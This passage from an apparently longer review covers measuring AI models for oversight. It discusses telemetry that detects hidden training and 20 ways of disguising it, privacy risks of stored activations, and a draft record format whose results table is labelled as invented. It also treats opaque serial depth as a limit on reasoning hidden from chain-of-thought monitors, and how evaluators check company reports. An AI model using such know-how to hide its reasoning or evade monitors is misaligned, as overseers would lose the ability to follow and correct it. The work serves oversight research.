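The variance also failed to predict whether an answer would be correct. An earlier analysis had suggested that it could detect errors in code before the model wrote them. When Chen compared failing and passing answers at matching positions, the AUROC was 61.9% at the end of the prompt, 60.4% just before the answer went wrong and 49.4% at the point where it did. Prompt length alone reached 64.2%. Chen tested only the variance, so a combination of particular anchors might still predict correctness. The method could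 give two models anchors with the same names, but Chen compares only the direction of the effects between models, not their values.

### What hardware counters measure

Some telemetry doesn't touch the model's computation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, an ICML workshop paper, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied whether a regulator could use such telemetry to tell when somebody is training a model. Once a second, they read nine counters that Nvidia's GPUs provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Across nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

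The counters can be used to tell training from ordinary use because in training the hardware also has to compute how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the output. Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways, such as mixing it with other work. When they tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not seen, it averaged 92.2%, though it detected fewer than 90% of cases for five of the 20. They assume that the operator can't falsify the counters, and preventing that would require special protection in the hardware.

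Reading the hardware counters has no measurable effect on speed, and it works equally well for transformers and other designs, as long as the workload's physical pattern is familiar. But the counters measure the workload and reveal almost nothing about the model's representations. A harmful prompt and a harmless one of the same length would normally produce nearly the same power draw. Classifiers trained on readings from one consumer graphics card also often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

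More detailed hardware measurements exist, but they can slow the program greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on Nsight Compute, a tool for finding faults in GPU programs, that increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

### Who could read the recordings?

Stored activations can reveal the text that produced them. Hossain and colleagues reconstructed passages from Mamba's recurrent state, recovering short ones almost perfectly and much of the longer ones. A full recording of the residual stream is probably easier to decode, since it has a separate vector for every token and the early layers stay close to the word itself. Removing the text from a log therefore doesn't make it anonymous if the activations remain.

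Summaries can also identify a text if someone already suspects what it was. Chen stored the anchor similarities for 402 pieces of generated code and their prompts. Running one of these texts through the same model again picked out the right record 99.3% of the time, and still did so 74% to 77% of the time after Chen replaced about a quarter of the generated tokens. A new answer to the same prompt matched the old record only 7% to 9% of the time, so the record identifies a particular exchange more than its topic. Chen found no evidence that the records could link a user's separate sessions, but flags them as a privacy risk.

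Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their datasets. A live probe can't do this in advance, because it runs on whatever input the model receives, but it can discard each activation within milliseconds. A company that keeps activations would have to protect and delete them like the conversations themselves. To delete one user's data, it needs to know which records are hers, and the request numbers that identify those records also make them easier to trace.

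Activations could also help a competitor copy a developer's model. Yu and colleagues trained small models to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one on a multiple-choice test. Those that learned from its activations as well as its outputs scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than those that learned from its outputs alone. A company could protect both kinds of secret by computing probe scores on its own machines and sending a regulator only the scores. The regulator would then have to trust that the company had run the agreed probe on the agreed model, because it couldn't check a two-byte score without the activation used to compute it.

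## What would a common measurement standard have to specify?

A common standard would specify what information has to accompany a measurement. To interpret a probe score of 0.8, for example, a regulator needs to know which model produced it, at which layer and token, on what texts, and what score a meaningless signal would have got. If two companies leave out different parts of this information, she can't compare their results, even if the measurements were comparable.

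### What existing conventions record

Software companies already share a vocabulary for logging what AI services do. It comes from OpenTelemetry, a general open-source project for software telemetry, and lets one monitoring tool read logs from many providers. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists 50 attributes. They include the model's name, the temperature, the messages sent and received, the number of tokens, the tools the model called and the delay before the answer begins. None holds an activation, a recurrent state, an attention weight or an expert's routing. The closest is the number of dimensions in an embedding, but that describes a vector the service returns as output.

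Some of the attributes would still be useful alongside an internal measurement. One counts the input tokens that came from the provider's cache, and this count shows how much of a prompt may be missing from a recording.

A company could also put a probe score in the attributes for evaluation results, which hold a name, a value, a label and an explanation. But OpenTelemetry warns that a value of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another, and leaves each implementer to document the labels. No attribute records the layer, the token position or the texts behind the score. The logged scores would therefore not be comparable, even though every monitoring tool could read them.

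The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists their status as "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, so they may have gained attributes since. They are an industry vocabulary and don't cover activations, but a document from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC or NIST (the international, European and US standards bodies) might.

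### Terms from metrology

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that results from AI evaluations are often impossible to compare because the field has no general theory of measurement. The paper is an extended abstract that outlines a research programme and reports no experiments. It proposes to draw on psychometrics, on the mathematics of when numbers can represent a property, and on metrology, the science of measurement behind units such as the metre. Four terms from metrology apply fairly directly to internal measurements.

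The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. For a probe, it could be the component of an activation along w, which the auditor can calculate, or the harmfulness of the request, which she has to infer. Perrier similarly separates an instrument's indication from the outcome that a researcher infers from it. A record that names only "harmfulness" omits the inference from the activation to the harmfulness of the request.

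Calibration relates an instrument's readings to known values. A shopkeeper can calibrate a scale by putting known weights on it. An auditor would calibrate a probe by running it on texts for which she knows the level of the measured property in each model.

Uncertainty is the range of values that the measurand could reasonably have, given everything known about the measurement. Traceability is a documented chain of calibrations linking a measurement to a shared reference. A shop scale can be traced to the kilogram, but a probe has no equivalent reference because nothing in a residual stream has a unit. The best substitute is probably a model that anyone can download, with a published checksum and a fixed set of texts. Laboratories could all measure this model first and publish their results, much as they once compared their weights with the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram.

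Perrier also wants researchers to declare four things with every measurement: the objects they measured, the numbers they assigned, the rule that connects the two, and the transformations of the numbers that would leave their meaning unchanged. Ranks on a leaderboard keep their meaning under any transformation that preserves order. A score with an arbitrary zero keeps its meaning only under changes of zero or unit. Energy use has a true zero, so it keeps its meaning only under a change of unit.

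The last of the four declarations matters for probes because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two texts from one group score 0 and 16, and two from another group score 4 and 9. The first group has the higher average, 8 against 6.5. Taking the square root of every score preserves the order, and therefore the AUROC, but the averages become 2 and 2.5, so the second group now has the higher one. Researchers who have validated a probe only by its AUROC can't tell which set of scores is right, so a difference between two averages may come only from the choice of scale.

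### Is it too early for a standard?

The measures are still changing, and a standard written now could lock in a bad one. If a standard had accepted a plain CKA above 0.7 as proof that two models are similar, wide models with nothing in common could have passed, because they can score as high as 0.80 by chance. Once contracts and regulations refer to a measure, replacing it can take years, and companies that score well on it have a reason to resist the change.

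One reply is that people can agree on the format of a record before they agree on the measures. A format that required the formula, the number of inputs and the chance level would have exposed this problem without requiring a choice between CKA and other measures, because the entry would have read "0.80, chance level 0.80". The format can also change. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing tools should keep using their current version of the conventions by default and add a setting for switching to the latest experimental one. If every record includes its format version, old and new records can be kept together.

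A standard format seems neutral for most fields, but not for all of them. A compulsory field for the layer works only if everyone counts layers in the same way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) asks whether a normalisation step is a separate layer or part of another, and two companies could answer differently for the same design. A complete record can also look more trustworthy than it is, because a probe that only detects long prompts could still have an entry in every field.

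### A draft record

Most fields in the following draft are there because leaving them out has misled researchers or easily could.

| Field | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with a checksum of the weights | An update changes the reading |
| Quantity | Formula, unit if any, and the transformations that preserve its meaning | "Neighbour overlap" is 1/2 by one formula and 1/3 by another |
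| Read point | Component, layer number and relative depth | Mamba's residual stream has lost a concept that its state still holds |
| Token position | Which token, or how the score combines several | An average hides a short harmful passage |
| Numerical precision | Bits per number, any clipping or rescaling, and whether recording changed the output | Clipping reverses a trend |
| Reference inputs | The texts, their number, and which ones are related | Everyday sentences make models look more alike than they are |
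| Chance level | Score after shuffling, and how many layers or settings the researcher tried | Unrelated wide models look similar |
| Controls | Results for the text alone, for output confidence and for an untrained network | The probe only detects wording |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the sources of variation it covers | A score rests on three unsafe responses |
| Validity range | Models, languages, text lengths and kinds of attack that someone has tested | A threshold set on short prompts fails on long ones |
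| Status | Measured, not recorded, withheld, or not defined for this architecture | A zero or a blank could mean any of these |

The status field distinguishes a measured zero from a measurement that does not apply or was not recorded. Attention entropy is zero when a token draws on only one earlier token. A pure Mamba model has no attention entropy, so a zero would be wrong, and a blank might mean that the recorder had failed. "Not recorded" would apply to the Nemotron attention cache that Wang and Reid did not read. In a hybrid such as Jamba2, attention entropy has a value only in the attention layers, so the record would have to list those layers.

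Researchers would have to report an uncertainty interval and state what they varied to calculate it, which might include the texts, the prompt template, the probe's random seed and the hardware. The usual calculation accounts only for the choice of texts, so it would give a narrow interval even for a probe whose scores change completely with another prompt template.

The next table fills in the draft for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, and Mamba-2.8B, an SSM with the same width and tokenizer. **Both records are illustrations. The two designs are real, but every result is invented.**

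| Field | Illustration: Pythia-2.8B | Illustration: Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and checksum; 32 layers, width 2,560 | Version and checksum; 64 blocks, width 2,560 |
| Quantity | AUROC of a linear probe for harmful requests, trained on this model | Same, trained on this model |
| Read point | Residual stream after layer 16, relative depth 0.50 | Residual stream after block 32, relative depth 0.50 |
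| Token position | Last token of the request | Same |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits, no clipping, output unchanged by recording | Same |
| Reference inputs | 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, none related | Same requests |
| Chance level | 50%; 95% of shuffles between 44% and 56%; one layer, chosen in advance | Same |
| Controls | Text alone 82%; output confidence 61%; untrained network 70% | Text alone 82%; output confidence 60%; untrained network 68% |
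| Result | 91% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 88% to 94%, for the choice of requests only | 85% to 91%, for the choice of requests only |
| Validity range | English, up to 200 tokens, no disguised requests | Same |
| Status | Measured | Measured |
| *Further reading:* attention entropy at layer 16 | 2.9 bits | Not defined for this architecture |
| *Further reading:* AUROC of a probe on the recurrent state | Not defined for this architecture | 90% |

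The probes score 9 and 6 points higher than the text-only control, so most of both scores could come from the wording of the requests.

The 3-point difference also doesn't show that harmful requests are easier to detect in Pythia. If the two results were independent, its margin of error would be about ±4.5 points. They aren't independent, because both models processed the same requests, and an auditor with the score for every request could probably estimate the difference more precisely. That is a good reason to attach the individual scores to each record, which at two bytes each would take only 800 bytes per model. Even then, the auditor would need invariance tests to establish that the two probes measure the same property.

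### A quantity computed from the design alone

Opaque serial depth needs few of these fields because it does not depend on the weights or the inputs. It is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can carry out without passing through something a person can read. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer can perform only a limited number of consecutive computations before it has to produce a token, so reasoning that needs many more must pass through the text, where people can monitor it. A design that lifts this limit would allow more reasoning to stay hidden.

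Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define depth with circuits. A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which performs a simple operation on one or two numbers. The depth of a function f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

The circuits must be of reasonable size, because an enormous lookup table could otherwise shorten a very deep computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points as interpretable, such as the tokens of a chain of thought, and measure depth only between those points. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum.

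Their main worked example is Gemma 3 1B, a small open transformer. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the additions can run in pairs: eight numbers become four, then two, then one. Counting every operation in this way gives each layer a depth of

45 + 7 log D + 2 log H + log F + 2 log T

Here D is the width (1,152), H is the size of an attention head (256), F is the number of neurons in the feed-forward block (6,912), and T is the number of tokens that the layer attends to. The logarithms are to base 2 and rounded up. The calculation then goes as follows:

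1. In 22 of the 26 layers, T is 512. Each has a depth of 45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 18 = 169, which makes 3,718 in total.
2. In the other four, T is the full context of 32,768 tokens. Each has a depth of 45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 30 = 181, which makes 724.
3. The embedding, the final normalisation and the output step add 19 + 17 + 12 = 48.
4. The sum is 4,490.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, get a lower figure of 1,954 for the same model (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026) because they use more powerful gates. Each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit values. One such value can hold two of Gemma's 16-bit activations, and a single gate can do several operations that Google DeepMind counts separately. Google DeepMind's public automatic calculator gives a higher figure of 5,728 because it misses some shortcuts that a person would find.

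A depth reported without its counting convention could therefore be off by a factor of nearly three. The ratio between two models is much more stable:

| Convention | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, by hand | 4,490 | 11,662 | 2.60 |
| Google DeepMind, automatic | 5,728 | 14,856 | 2.59 |
| Redwood Research, approximate formula | 1,976 | 5,332 | 2.70 |

The last row uses L(4 log D + log T + 17) for a model with L layers, again rounding the logarithms up. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret design's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, and measuring both depths with the same method and the same effort to find shortcuts.

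Because depth belongs to the function, the way that software happens to run a model doesn't affect it. This matters for SSMs. Mamba's state seems to need 32,768 consecutive updates for a text of 32,768 tokens. But each update is linear in the previous state, so two updates can merge into one:

s₂ = (A₂A₁)s₀ + (A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂)

Merging two neighbouring updates gives a result with the same form as a single update, so the merged pairs can themselves be merged, and 15 rounds are enough for the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Older recurrent networks apply a non-linear function at each update, which generally prevents this merging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these networks a depth that grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

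Comparisons of depth can still mix the effects of different causes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token, and suggest that expert layers reduce depth. But the first model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. Scaling Gemma's depth to 28 layers would reduce it to about 6,600, so most of the difference comes from the number of layers.

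### What depth leaves out

The largest disagreement is over what counts as interpretable. Some experimental models pass on a weighted mixture of several tokens at each reasoning step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat these mixtures as interpretable, because they consist of tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such mixtures don't appear in the human text the model learned from. If a model takes 1,000 of these steps before answering, the two groups' depths differ by a factor of about 1,000, a much larger difference than the choice of gates makes.

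Sheffield and colleagues count a point as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce its outputs there from material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added outputs that lack such a meaning. They also must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. The rule is designed so that anyone who knows the design and the training plan can check these conditions before training starts. It therefore doesn't account for later changes to the text, and the depth stays the same even if ordinary training gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish.

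Depth also counts steps regardless of how much they could contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 steps per run, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any significant hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high depth a flaw in their definition. They also note that depth barely changes when several deeply recurrent models exchange unreadable vectors instead of readable text, and suggest also tracking the group's total computation.

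Depth limits what a model could do without showing it in its written reasoning, but it doesn't measure what the model does, since a network with random weights has the same depth as a trained one of the same design. Neither preprint tests whether depth predicts how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor but say the cause is unclear.

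### Checking readings from closed models

Perrier lists proprietary systems among the main obstacles to measuring AI, since outsiders may see only the outputs. Developers could still report a lot without releasing weights, and depth is probably the easiest place to start. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't work out a number from this. Giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's would have been far more useful and revealed little more about Astra.

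Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how outsiders could verify such a figure without seeing the design. The company would publish its method, also apply it to open models, and let an independent evaluator interview its staff. Employees could also report false claims to the evaluator. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases.

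Interviews can work for a model's depth because many engineers have to know its design, and a false figure would require all of them to keep quiet. They are weaker evidence for a probe score, which one person may have computed. An evaluator could test probe scores with texts whose labels only she knows. If the company made up the scores, their AUROC would be close to 50%. The company could still run the probe on a different model, so she should also send the texts to the public service. She can then compare its answers with those in the records, allowing for how often two ordinary runs differ. This comparison isn't possible for a model the company uses only internally.

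Random inspection would cover internal models too. The company first publishes checksums of the weights and of all its records, so that it can't alter them later. The evaluator then picks 60 records at random and watches the company recompute them on its own machines. If 5% of the records are false, the probability that her sample contains at least one of these is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The recomputed scores may differ slightly because of rounding, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

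For comparisons between models, a company could publish neighbour lists. With 10,000 public texts and k = 10, the lists would contain 100,000 text indices, and anyone could use them to calculate mKNN between the company's model and an open one. Releasing all the distances between the texts would permit more kinds of comparison but reveal much more. If the distances are Euclidean, they determine the activations on those texts except for a shift and a rotation or reflection, and activations can help a competitor copy a model.

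A company can pass all these checks even if it has measured twenty things and reported only the three most flattering. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the quantities, layers and texts before the company takes any measurements. A reading may also stop tracking what it was meant to measure if developers use it as a training target. Redwood Research wants evaluators to see the unredacted results of the company's monitorability experiments and to run experiments of their own. It also wants them to publish their findings, for example every six months, with trade secrets removed.
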